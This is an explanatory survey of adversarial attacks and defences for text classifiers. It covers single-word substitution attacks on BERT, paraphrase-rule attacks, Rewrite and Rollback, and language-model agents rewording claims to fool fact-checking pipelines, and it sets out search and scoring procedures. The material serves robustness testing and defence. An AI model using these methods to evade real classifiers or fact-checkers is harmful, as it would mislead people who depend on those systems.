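This works for any set of texts and words. With N texts and V words, each word w flips N × κ(w) texts, so the number of flipping pairs is N times the sum of all the κ values. Dividing by the total number of pairs, N × V, cancels the N:

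ρ = 1 − (1/V) × Σ κ(w)

So ρ is one minus the average κ.

In the example, every text has at least one word that flips it, so an attack that tried all three words would succeed on 100% of the texts, even though ρ is 67%. A real vocabulary widens the gap. The BERT news classifier had a ρ of about 91%, yet the attack that Xu and colleagues designed succeeded on 82.7% of its texts. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and Xu and colleagues counted only the roughly 20,000 that are whole words. If 9% of those can flip an average text, an attacker, who needs only one, can choose from about 1,800.

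ρ has the advantage of showing partial progress. If retraining cut the number of those words from 1,800 to 800, ρ would rise from 91% to 96%, but the attack success rate might not change.

### Estimating κ without trying every word

A 20-word review has 400,000 one-word variants if any of 20,000 words can go in each position. Xu and colleagues tried every variant to get exact values, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news classifier and 115 hours for the film-review classifier. Few developers could spend that long testing after every change to a model, so the researchers also designed a faster estimate, which needs white-box access.

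The estimate starts by replacing one word of the text with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a missing word. The classifier scores the masked text, and one backward pass gives the gradient g, which measures how the log probability of the correct label would change with a small change to the mask's vector. For every word w in the vocabulary, the estimated log probability with w in that position is:

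u(w) = log f(y | masked text) + g · (e(w) − e(mask))

Here f(y | masked text) is the probability of the correct label y, e(w) is the vector for the word w, and the dot is an inner product. Suppose the correct label has a log probability of −0.2 given the masked text, or a probability of about 82%. If the inner product for "Linux" is −1.5, the estimate is −1.7, or about 18%, so "Linux" is worth trying. Only e(w) differs from word to word, so one pass through the classifier is enough to compute the estimate for every word in the vocabulary.

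The formula's estimates are inexact because it assumes the score changes in a straight line from the mask to the new word. The algorithm therefore tests the substitutions on the classifier, starting with the lowest estimate, and stops after 512 failures in a row. It then tries words that have already changed the classification of many other texts with the same label, each in its most promising position, with the same limit on failures. On film reviews, this took an average of 12,242 queries per text, about 3% of the number needed to try every substitution.

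Stopping early can miss flips but never adds false ones, so developers should read the estimated κ as a lower bound and the estimated ρ as an upper bound. The estimated ρ was 91.5% for the news classifier, compared with an exact value of 90.9%, and 86.4% for film reviews, compared with 83.8%.

### The most powerful words

In the exact calculation, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and at least 12.4% of the film reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 20 of them, could each flip 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews. Those two figures are probably the minimum for the group, because Xu and colleagues give "Linux" alone a κ of 49% on news.

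Seven of the ten most powerful words for the news classifier were related to technology. A match report doesn't become technology news because one word changes to "Linux", so this looks like a spurious feature, much like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Xu and colleagues found that deleting one of the ten words from news texts that contained it barely affected accuracy, but substituting it into texts that lacked it lowered accuracy severely. The classifier can evidently recognise a technology story without the word, but adding the word is often enough to make it misclassify a story about something else.

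The film-review list is harder to interpret because most of its top ten are negative words such as "never". Putting "never" into a favourable review may well make it unfavourable, in which case the new label is correct, but κ still counts the change as a flip. Neither κ nor ρ accounts for meaning or grammar, so an auditor can use a high κ to decide where to look, but someone still has to read the altered texts.

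For the same reason, a ρ of 100% would be a poor target for a sentiment classifier. If no single word could change the label, "a good film" and "a bad film" would get the same label.

In the paper, almost half is the share of texts that a word in the top 0.1% can flip. Chandler makes a much stronger claim, that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could "account for almost half of all these reversals of classification" in some applications. The average word could flip 16.2% of the film reviews, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of the pairs of word and review that produce a flip (0.1 / 16.2). A developer who blocked those 20 words would leave nearly all of the flips possible.

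### SP-Attack

Xu and colleagues turned the word list into an attack called SP-Attack, where SP stands for single-word perturbation. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ and considers each of them in every position of the text. It tests these candidates on the classifier until it has found 50 that change the label or has none left. It then gives each successful candidate a score:

score = 3 × similarity − 20 × (perplexity of new text / perplexity of original)

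A sentence encoder computes the similarity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so clumsy wording raises it. The attack returns the candidate with the highest score.

Against BERT, SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the film reviews. Xu and colleagues also attacked DistilBERT, the smaller version of BERT, and added a hate speech dataset and SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews. The attack succeeded at least 73% of the time in all eight combinations of classifier and dataset, and in four of them it beat the best attack that could change several words.

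Once the list exists, the attack also needs fewer queries than CLARE. On film reviews it took 470 per text, against 1,460 for CLARE. But building the list takes 12,242 queries for every text used. If a developer builds it from 1,000 reviews, the whole procedure uses fewer queries than CLARE only after about 12,000 attacked texts. The list may still be worth building for an audit, since it shows which words to investigate. Outsiders cannot compute it without the classifier's gradients, but Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could leak it, and using it then takes no special access.

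To check the altered texts, the researchers took from each dataset 100 texts for which SP-Attack, TextFooler and CLARE had all changed the classifier's label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each attack's version with the original label and could agree, disagree or say they were not sure. They agreed with the label on 87% of SP-Attack's news texts, 82% of CLARE's and 80% of TextFooler's. For film reviews, the figures were 93%, 83% and 69%, in the same order.

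With the correction from the previous section, SP-Attack's valid success rate is about 72% on news and 87% on film reviews. Both may be too high, because showing people a label and asking whether they agree probably encourages them to agree. When Dyrmishi and colleagues had participants choose the label themselves, only 55% of CLARE's short reviews kept their original label, compared with 83% here. The order of the three attacks is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and it makes sense that changing one word alters the meaning less than changing several.

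Single words can also mislead models that rank texts. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the word closest in meaning to a search query as a whole and inserted it into a document where it raised the document's score most. With a BERT-based ranking model, this moved the document up the results in up to 91% of attempts, by 13 places on average.

### SP-Defense and its rivals

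SP-Defense continues the classifier's training with extra examples, each a training text with a change to its wording and the original label. It produces them in three ways:

- Random augmentation replaces a randomly chosen word with another random word.
- Gradient-based augmentation makes the substitution that should lower the correct label's score most. It takes the gradient on the unmasked text, which is less exact than masking each position in turn but needs only one pass per text.
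- Special-word augmentation uses words that are much more common in another class than in the text's own. It covers words missing from the classifier's own vocabulary, which an attacker might still use.

Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense with random augmentation alone and with A2T, an established method of adversarial training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") because most attacks are too slow to run repeatedly during training. Like TextFooler, A2T replaces words with synonyms, but it uses gradients to rank the words and a smaller encoder to check similarity. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Before each round of training, A2T attacks the current version of the classifier until it has generated new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training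 set. Yoo and Qi found that generating more did not reliably help.

The table gives SP-Attack's success rate against each version of the classifier.

| Classifier and dataset | Original | Random augmentation | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT, film reviews | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
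| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| DistilBERT, news | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |

On average, SP-Defense lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points for BERT and 21 for DistilBERT. A2T lowered it by 15 and 5 points, and random augmentation by 8 points and less than 1 point. The best result was for BERT on news, where the rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. Chandler's starting figure of 66% for this case is the rate after random augmentation, so the press account understates the improvement over the original classifier.

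On film reviews, SP-Defense did not make DistilBERT more robust to SP-Attack, which succeeded 73.2% of the time before retraining and 73.4% after. The original figure looks unusually low, since random augmentation and A2T both left the classifier much more vulnerable. Retraining with SP-Defense did raise ρ from 85.6% to 99.8%, but Xu and colleagues measured this on training texts, and the classifier had just been retrained on altered versions of them. On test texts, ρ rose only from 72.7% to 79.6%, so about a fifth of the vocabulary could still flip an average review. A developer who tracks ρ should measure it on texts kept out of the retraining.

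The results for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, were just as uneven. SP-Attack's success rate fell from 78.7% to 14.9% on news and from 85.9% to 26.9% on film reviews, but on SST-2 it rose slightly, from 68.1% to 70.8%.

SP-Defense lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points for BERT and DistilBERT, and accuracy on news rose slightly. The small sentiment classifier that Morris and colleagues trained against TextFooler lost 15 points. Retraining BERT with SP-Defense took 1.1 to 1.4 hours, compared with 3.5 to 15 hours for A2T.

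SP-Defense may teach sentiment classifiers the wrong labels, because it keeps the original label even when the substitution changes the meaning. A favourable review can still enter the training data as favourable after "never" has been substituted into it. Yoo and Qi saw a related problem in a variant of A2T that lets BERT choose the replacement words, as BAE does. A2T with synonyms raised BERT's clean accuracy on long film reviews from 94.0% to 94.5%, while the variant lowered it to 93.1%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's words often changed the meaning. Clean accuracy might not reveal such damage if few test reviews depend on a single word. Negation templates like those of Ribeiro and colleagues would test for it more directly.

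### Does training against one attack protect against others?

Xu and colleagues also ran TextFooler, BAE and CLARE against the classifiers retrained with SP-Defense. The three attacks, four datasets and two classifiers made 24 comparisons, and the attack success rate fell in 20 of them. Most of the falls were small, and the average change over all 24 comparisons was 4.6 points, compared with about 26 points for SP-Attack. Five of the 20 falls were under 1.5 points, which could easily be chance in samples of 1,000 texts.

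When the researchers counted only successes that changed a single word, the rate fell in all 24 comparisons, by 11 points on average. So the retraining fixed part of the weakness it targeted, but an attack allowed to change more words can often get around the fix. CLARE's one-word success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 59.6% to 41.7%, while its overall success rate fell only from 90.0% to 80.4%.

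A2T shows the same pattern. The table gives the attack success rates Yoo and Qi measured against BERT before and after A2T training. Two other synonym attacks, PWWS and PSO, take their substitutes from the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet, respectively.

| Attack | Long film reviews (IMDB) | One-sentence film reviews (MR) | Business reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
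| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

Protection carried over well on long film reviews but hardly at all on one-sentence reviews, except against PSO. Some of the attacks that still succeeded probably don't reveal classifier errors, because TextFooler allows larger changes in meaning than A2T does.

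An attack's success rate can also fall without the classifier becoming more robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues rescaled a film-review classifier's raw scores so that its confidence in every answer was almost 100%, which changed none of its labels. Yet its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, because deleting a word no longer moved the score enough for the attack to identify which words mattered. The adversarial examples still existed, and most of the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers corrected the confidence.

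Some forms of adversarial training produce this overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling a classifier's confidence before attacking it. SP-Attack is probably less affected than TextFooler because its final search checks only whether the label changes, but it still uses gradients to choose its 50 words.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues tested only small language models, but in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers with up to 14 billion parameters by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. Without adversarial training, size helped only on some tasks. In spam detection, one model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than a 124-million-parameter model from the same family. With adversarial training, larger models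 learned more from each adversarial example and were often harder to fool with a kind of attack they had not trained on. But if attacker and developer both doubled their computing power, the attack success rate still went up.

Retraining a classifier on one kind of attack seems to protect it better against similar attacks than against different ones. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) retrained a BERT spam filter on messages with extra characters, some visible and some invisible, and tested it on other kinds of edits. On five other visible edits, such as deleted or swapped letters, the filter came within 2.3 points of a version trained on every attack. On messages with look-alike letters from other alphabets, it caught 79.7% of the spam, while the version trained on every attack caught 99.5%.

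The original filter already caught between 94% and 97% of the visibly edited spam, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. The second is more encouraging than the gap makes it seem, because the original filter had caught only 41.3% of messages with look-alike letters.

The fully trained filter also has a drawback that clean accuracy can hide. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but the share of legitimate messages it marked as spam rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, false alarms rise from about 5% of flagged messages to about 14%.

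Training on word changes gives little protection against inserted sentences. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts to rank them, including rerankers, which order search results. They inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the passage's score rose. The attack succeeded 21.1% of the time on a reranker without adversarial training and 21.8% after training on gradient-guided word substitutions. Training on inserted sentences cut the success rate to 0.2%, but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word substitutions.

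Tamber and colleagues got the broadest protection by combining several kinds of training. Inserting sentences succeeded against the resulting reranker only 0.3% of the time, and an attacker needed an average of 151 word substitutions to push an irrelevant passage to the top, up from 62. The substitution attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time with a limit of 512 search steps. They chose a high limit because a smaller one can make a model look much more robust than it is.

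## Paraphrase attacks and the general rules drawn from them

People usually change more than one word when they rephrase a thought. They contract "what is" to "what's", or turn "great photography" into "the photography was great". A sentence-level attack tests whether a classifier can handle such rewording. Because each paraphrase changes several things at once, a developer can learn little about what to fix from a long list of paraphrases that fooled the classifier.

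*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows how to condense such a list into a few general rules. A semantically equivalent adversarial rule, or SEAR, is a search-and-replace instruction, such as changing "movie" to "film", that preserves meaning but makes the model err on many texts.

The researchers applied the method to a film-review classifier, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about images, and a system that answers questions about a paragraph. Only the film-review model is a text classifier in the usual sense, but the method works the same way on all three because it needs only a model's answers.

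### From paraphrases to rules

The method starts by translating a sentence into French and Portuguese and back into English, which produces many candidate paraphrases. It scores each candidate x′ of the original x by:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that x comes back unchanged. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets only a small share of the probability, and dividing P(x′|x) by P(x|x) keeps them from all scoring poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which paraphrases preserved the original meaning and set the threshold at 0.0008 to match their judgments, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass.

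The method keeps the paraphrases that change a correct answer to a wrong one. For a picture of a pink tray, the image system answered "What color is the tray?" correctly but answered "green" when the question began "What colour" or "Which color".

To turn a paraphrase into a rule, the method finds the shortest run of words that changed, here "What" to "Which". It also proposes versions that include neighbouring words, such as "What color" to "Which color", and others that replace words with their parts of speech, such as "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN". It then applies every rule to the whole dataset and keeps only those that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time. The rule "What" to "Which" fails because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?", but "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" passes.

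Thousands of failures can still leave too many rules to read, so the method picks a small set R that covers as many failures as possible:

maximise Σₓ max over r in R of [S(x, r(x)) × flip(x, r)]

Here r(x) is the text after rule r, and flip(x, r) is 1 if the rule produces a valid error on x and 0 otherwise. Because of the inner maximum, each text counts only once, however many rules flip it. Suppose rule A flips texts 1 to 5, rule B flips texts 1 to 4, and rule C flips texts 6 and 7, all with equal scores. The best pair is A and C, even though B flips twice as many texts as C, because A already flips every text that B flips. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the method repeatedly adds the rule that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

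Finally, a person reads the selected rules with examples of their effects and decides which ones are bugs. The translation models make mistakes that only this step catches. For instance, the models proposed changing "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?", and the human judges rejected the rule.

### What the rules found

The table shows some of the rules and the share of previously correct answers that each one made wrong.

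| System | Rule | Example before the change | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | "It is a really good show to watch" | 4% |
| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" | 2% |
| Film reviews | "film" → "movie" | "Excellent film" | 1% |
| Film reviews | "this" → "that" | "Now this is a movie I really dislike" | 1% |
| Image questions | "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" | "What color is the jet?" | 3.9% |
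| Image questions | "Who is" → "Who's", and similar | "Who is holding the baby?" | 3.3% |
| Image questions | "color" → "colour" | "What color is the tray?" | 2.2% |
| Paragraph questions | "?" → "??" | "How long is the Rhine?" | 3% |

Each of these percentages measures the effect of one fixed edit applied to the whole dataset. Synonym attacks have much higher success rates, but they search for a new way to break each text. People also make these fixed edits all the time without trying to deceive a classifier. The four rules for image questions together flipped more than 10% of the answers, which Ribeiro and colleagues call a critical concern for anyone deciding whether to release the system.

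### Why a rule is more useful than a list of failures

A developer can read ten rules in a few minutes but will tire long before finishing a thousand altered sentences, and may not see what the sentences have in common. Each rule's flip rate also helps the developer decide which fault to fix first. From a single failed text, the developer cannot tell whether the fault is rare or affects one text in 25.

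The rules can also suggest why a model fails. The image system's training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", so it had not been trained on any that began with "Which". Its errors on "colour" probably come from training data written by Americans. In the film-review examples, using "film" changed the prediction from negative to positive, and using "movie" changed it from positive to negative. This suggests that the classifier had learned to treat "film" as a sign of praise and "movie" as a sign of criticism. A developer could check for this spurious feature by counting how often each word appears in the positive and negative training reviews.

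A developer can also easily reuse a rule, either by applying it to the training data to make new examples or by running it as a regression test on the next version of the classifier. An old list of failed texts is less useful for testing a new version, as TextFooler's poor transfer between models showed.

### People against the search

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether skilled people could find the same rules by hand. The 26 participants had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They could edit examples, write search-and-replace rules and immediately see how many errors each rule caused. They chose their best rules, up to ten, then judged 20 generated rules for each task and kept up to ten that preserved the meaning.

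| | Image questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Answers flipped by the generated rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging generated rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The generated rules caused three to five times as many errors and took less of the experts' time. The time comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because it excludes the computer's search and because the experts had already spent 15 minutes with each model before they began judging. The experts' check was still necessary, since on average they accepted 17.3 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 of the 20 for image questions.

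The gap between people and the automatic method was much smaller when they attacked one sentence at a time. Crowd workers with ten attempts per film review found a valid adversarial paraphrase in 25% of trials, and the automatic method found one in 26%. When workers chose from the method's five best suggestions, they found one in 33%.

People and the translation models also tended to succeed on different sentences. In about 31% of the film-review trials, only one of the two found a valid paraphrase. The automatic paraphrases changed nine characters on average and the human ones 43, because people reordered whole sentences. One worker turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point". The translation models would be unlikely to propose this change because they tend to preserve sentence structure. Such paraphrases are hard to express as search-and-replace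 rules, so a rule-based audit can miss the faults they expose.

### Retraining on the rules, and testing again

To fix the faults, Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, 16 for film reviews and four for image questions. They applied these rules to the training data, added the altered texts to it with their original labels, and retrained both models. They then applied the rules to validation texts that the models had answered correctly.

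| | Errors after applying the rules | Errors on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.6% → 3.4% | 22.1% → 21.3% |
| Image questions | 12.6% → 1.4% | 44.4% → 45.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary texts changed no more than it does when a model is retrained with a different random seed, so the repair did little or no harm there. However, the test used the same rules as the training, so it shows that the models learned to ignore these particular edits but not whether they became more robust to other rewordings.

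The method can also detect only inconsistent answers to paraphrases, as Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) point out in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. If a classifier gives the same wrong label to every version of "I couldn't wait to leave", no paraphrase will expose the error. CheckList, the template method described earlier, covers such cases because the tester specifies the right answer. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

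In Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest, a language model writes new tests similar to those that the classifier has failed or nearly failed, and a person keeps the valid ones. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. But repairs based on these tests often overcorrected. When Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment classifier to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. They needed another round of testing and retraining to find and fix the new fault.

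Even after repeated rounds of testing and retraining, a model may still have many bugs that the testers' method doesn't find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Ribeiro and Lundberg had tested and retrained it until new failures became hard to find. A different tool, CoDev, quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug for each concept they had set out to fix.

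### Rewrite and Rollback

Later attacks mostly tried to improve individual altered texts instead of looking for rules. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021), short for Rewrite and Rollback, judges each change by fluency, similarity to the original text and misclassification together. Earlier attacks such as TextFooler and CLARE pick whichever change hurts the classifier most, which often means changing a word essential to the meaning. The 2022 version of *R&R* added the rollback step.

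In a rewrite step, the attack masks a few consecutive words, usually three, and samples a replacement that may be one word longer or shorter. BERT proposes words that fit the context, and a word embedding favours those that restore the lost meaning. The attack then calculates a critique score for the new sentence u:

C(u) = 5 × min(1 − ppl(u)/ppl(x), 0) + 20 × min(sim(u, x) − 0.95, 0) + 2 × min(log p(wrong) − log p(right), 0)

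Perplexity (ppl) and similarity to the original x (sim) mean the same as in SP-Attack's score. The last term compares the classifier's probabilities for the most likely wrong label and the right one. No term can rise above zero, so the attack gains nothing by making a sentence more fluent than the original or by fooling the classifier more thoroughly than necessary.

The attack accepts any change that raises the score, and accepts a change that lowers it with probability e^(new score − old score). Suppose the classifier gives an unaltered review a probability of 0.9 for the right label and 0.1 for the wrong one. The review's score is then 2 × log(0.1/0.9), or −4.4.

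- One candidate raises perplexity by 10%, has a similarity of 0.93, and lowers the right label's probability to 0.8. It scores −0.5 − 0.4 − 2.8 = −3.7, so the attack accepts it.
- Another raises perplexity by 10% and has no other effect on the score. It scores −4.9, and the attack accepts it with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%.

The second candidate may matter in combination with a later change, but a greedy search like TextFooler's would never keep it because it looks useless. Every ten steps, the rollback undoes each single-word edit that the misclassification doesn't depend on. This brings the text closer to the original and makes it clearer which changes mattered.

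The table gives success rates against BERT, counting only altered texts with a similarity of at least 0.95. The last column shows how much crowd workers agreed that the Rewrite and Rollback texts still had their original label, with "not sure" counted as half.

| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | Rewrite and Rollback | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% | 85% |
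| Question types | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 89% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% | 76% |
| Fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% | not rated |

Averaged over the five datasets, Rewrite and Rollback beat CLARE by 16.2 percentage points on BERT, 12.8 on RoBERTa and 14.0 on a fastText classifier. Correcting for changed labels reduces Rewrite and Rollback's success on hate speech to about 42%, still above CLARE's corrected 25%.

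Some of its successes are plainly classifier errors. A review that called a film "pure junk" was classified as positive after "the impressive cast list" changed to "this impressive cast list". An insult that told someone to "go back under your rock" was classified as harmless after "your" changed to "the". These edits resemble the "this" to "that" rule of 2018, but the attack doesn't look for patterns across texts, so the developer has to look for them separately.

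Xu and colleagues conclude that existing defences don't work well against the attack, but one of the two they tried, a filter that removes improbable words, cut its success rate from 54.1% to 22.3% on news topics and from 57.0% to 23.1% on fake news. They ran the filter on finished adversarial texts, so an attack designed with the filter in mind might do better. The other defence, SHIELD, modifies the classifier's last layer. It reduced the success rate on news topics to 30.6% but did not help on fake news.

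### People and language models expose different errors

Auditors can now ask a general-purpose language model to rewrite a whole text, without translation models or masked words, but the rewriter's tendencies affect which faults the audit finds. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, showed this with a classifier that labels personal stories as true or made up. It was right on 78% of test stories. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, each had up to ten attempts to flip a story's label by rewording it, and received the classifier's confidence after every attempt.

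| Change in the classifier's label | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up story accepted as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True story rejected as made up | 52.2% | 4.2% |

A developer who tested with only the language model would conclude that the classifier almost never mistakes a reworded true story for a lie, but people's rewordings caused that mistake half the time. Text analysis suggests this is because people increased or decreased the cues associated with lying depending on their goal, while Llama made much the same changes either way, and those changes happened to make stories look true. The study used one classifier and simple prompts, so a different language model might change stories in other ways.

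Pfründer and colleagues asked raters whether each rewrite followed realistically from a short summary of the original story. They excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about a quarter of the total, so the human results cover only the better ones. They had no reason to exclude any of Llama's rewrites on this basis.

The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. A single plain paraphrase made 35.4% of the made-up stories pass as true, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt of the deliberate attack. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the researchers had chosen stories on which the classifier was unusually confident. Still, someone who uses a language model to tidy a statement's grammar could unintentionally change the classifier's verdict. A plain paraphrase test takes little effort, and developers should probably run one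 before a full attack.

### Language-model agents against fact-checking pipelines

Many current systems are pipelines, in which several components pass text to one another to produce a label. A fact-checking pipeline, for example, retrieves evidence about a claim and uses it to infer whether the claim is true. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested four such pipelines on 500 political claims. One language-model agent reworded each claim, and another revised the first agent's instructions after every failure. The agents received only the pipeline's verdict, without scores, and could query it up to ten times per claim.

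The table also shows the effect of a defence that simplifies each claim before the pipeline reads it.

| Pipeline | How it finds evidence | Accuracy on original claims | Attack success | With simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | keyword matching | 61.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Verifact | Google Search | 82.4% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL | Google Search | 71.2% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Perplexity | live web search | 86.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

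Word-level attacks such as TextFooler and CLARE succeeded at most 3.9% of the time on the three modern pipelines. These attacks need a classifier's scores, so they had to target a stand-in classifier and relied on the results carrying over to the pipelines. A version of the new attack that never revised its instructions is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded 14.6% to 35.9% of the time. Most of the new attack's success therefore comes from rewording whole sentences, and the second agent adds five to ten percentage points.

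ClaimBuster, an older system, failed mostly at the retrieval stage. When a claim was reworded, its keyword search often found nothing and it returned "not enough info", which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. This is a weakness, but it is less harmful than calling a false claim true, so developers should report the two separately.

The researchers also compared the successful rewrites for all four pipelines with the original claims. The rewrites used more hedging words such as "reportedly" and "might", ran 28% to 54% longer, and had a different sentence structure. Bethany and colleagues associate these changes with retrieval failures, where they make the claim harder to match to evidence. The rewrites also had about a college reading level instead of eighth grade, which probably disrupts inference because the evidence is in simpler language. These links are only correlations, because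 nobody tested a rewriter limited to one kind of change and the attack does not show which stage failed.

The hedging may also make some attacks invalid, because a false claim can become defensible once it includes "might" or "reportedly", and then the pipeline's new answer is not an error. Every rewrite had to pass automatic checks of similarity and meaning, but people had calibrated those checks on other examples and did not review the successful attacks.

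Bethany and colleagues draw several lessons for developers:

- Replace keyword matching with a search that recognises meaning, preferably over live sources.
- Connect retrieval and inference closely, so that a mismatch between the claim and the evidence does less damage.
- Simplify the input first, removing needless qualifiers and complicated phrasing.
- Make adversarial testing a standard part of evaluation for high-stakes pipelines.

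The evidence for the design advice is weak because it comes from only four systems, which differ in many ways. The researchers associate higher accuracy with greater robustness, yet Verifact was more accurate than ICL and easier to fool. The evidence for simplification is stronger, since it reduced attack success by 40% to 65% in relative terms. Even with simplification, ClaimBuster's keyword search still failed on most reworded claims.

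Simplification is also a form of paraphrase, however, and plain paraphrasing changed many verdicts in the deception study. The measurements here cover only adversarial rewrites, so a developer would need to check how the simplifier affects accuracy on ordinary claims. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that language models gave scientific papers higher scores when an attacker paraphrased the abstract. It proposes a similar remedy, rewording submissions before they are scored, but describes this as only a partial mitigation.

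This kind of audit is affordable. The attack cost 30 to 50 cents per claim, or $150 to $250 per pipeline, and reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four attempts.

### Stating the correction in words

Retraining on altered texts teaches a classifier by example, but sometimes the developer already knows the correction and could write it in one sentence. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) introduces a classifier that accepts such sentences, called patches. Each patch has a condition and a consequence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

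The system has two added parts. A gating head estimates the probability g that the condition c applies to the text x. An interpreter head I produces a new prediction from the text and the consequence q. The final prediction mixes this with the original classifier's output f:

g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x)

In an example with invented numbers, the original classifier gives the review "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.20 probability of being positive. If the gating head returns 0.90 and the interpreter head 0.95, the patched probability is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gating head should return a value near zero, which would leave the original prediction almost unchanged.

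Murty and colleagues trained both heads once, on synthetic examples. Some examples used made-up words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could get the right answer only by reading the patch. After that, developers can add, edit or delete patches without further training. The researchers wrote their patches after looking at 10 to 20 errors per dataset.

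| Test data | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews that mention stars, accuracy | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Yelp reviews with slang such as "bomb", accuracy | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Clothing reviews, accuracy | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Whether a text describes two people as married, F1 | 65.5 | 72.9 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Murty and colleagues needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches by ordinary retraining on the star reviews, and more than 100 on the marriage data. Sixteen were enough for the slang reviews, but retraining on more slang examples made the classifier worse at handling the same words in their usual sense, as in "The manager was a dope". The patched classifier got all of those control sentences right. A simple fix that replaced "bomb" with "good" everywhere got 88.1% of them right.

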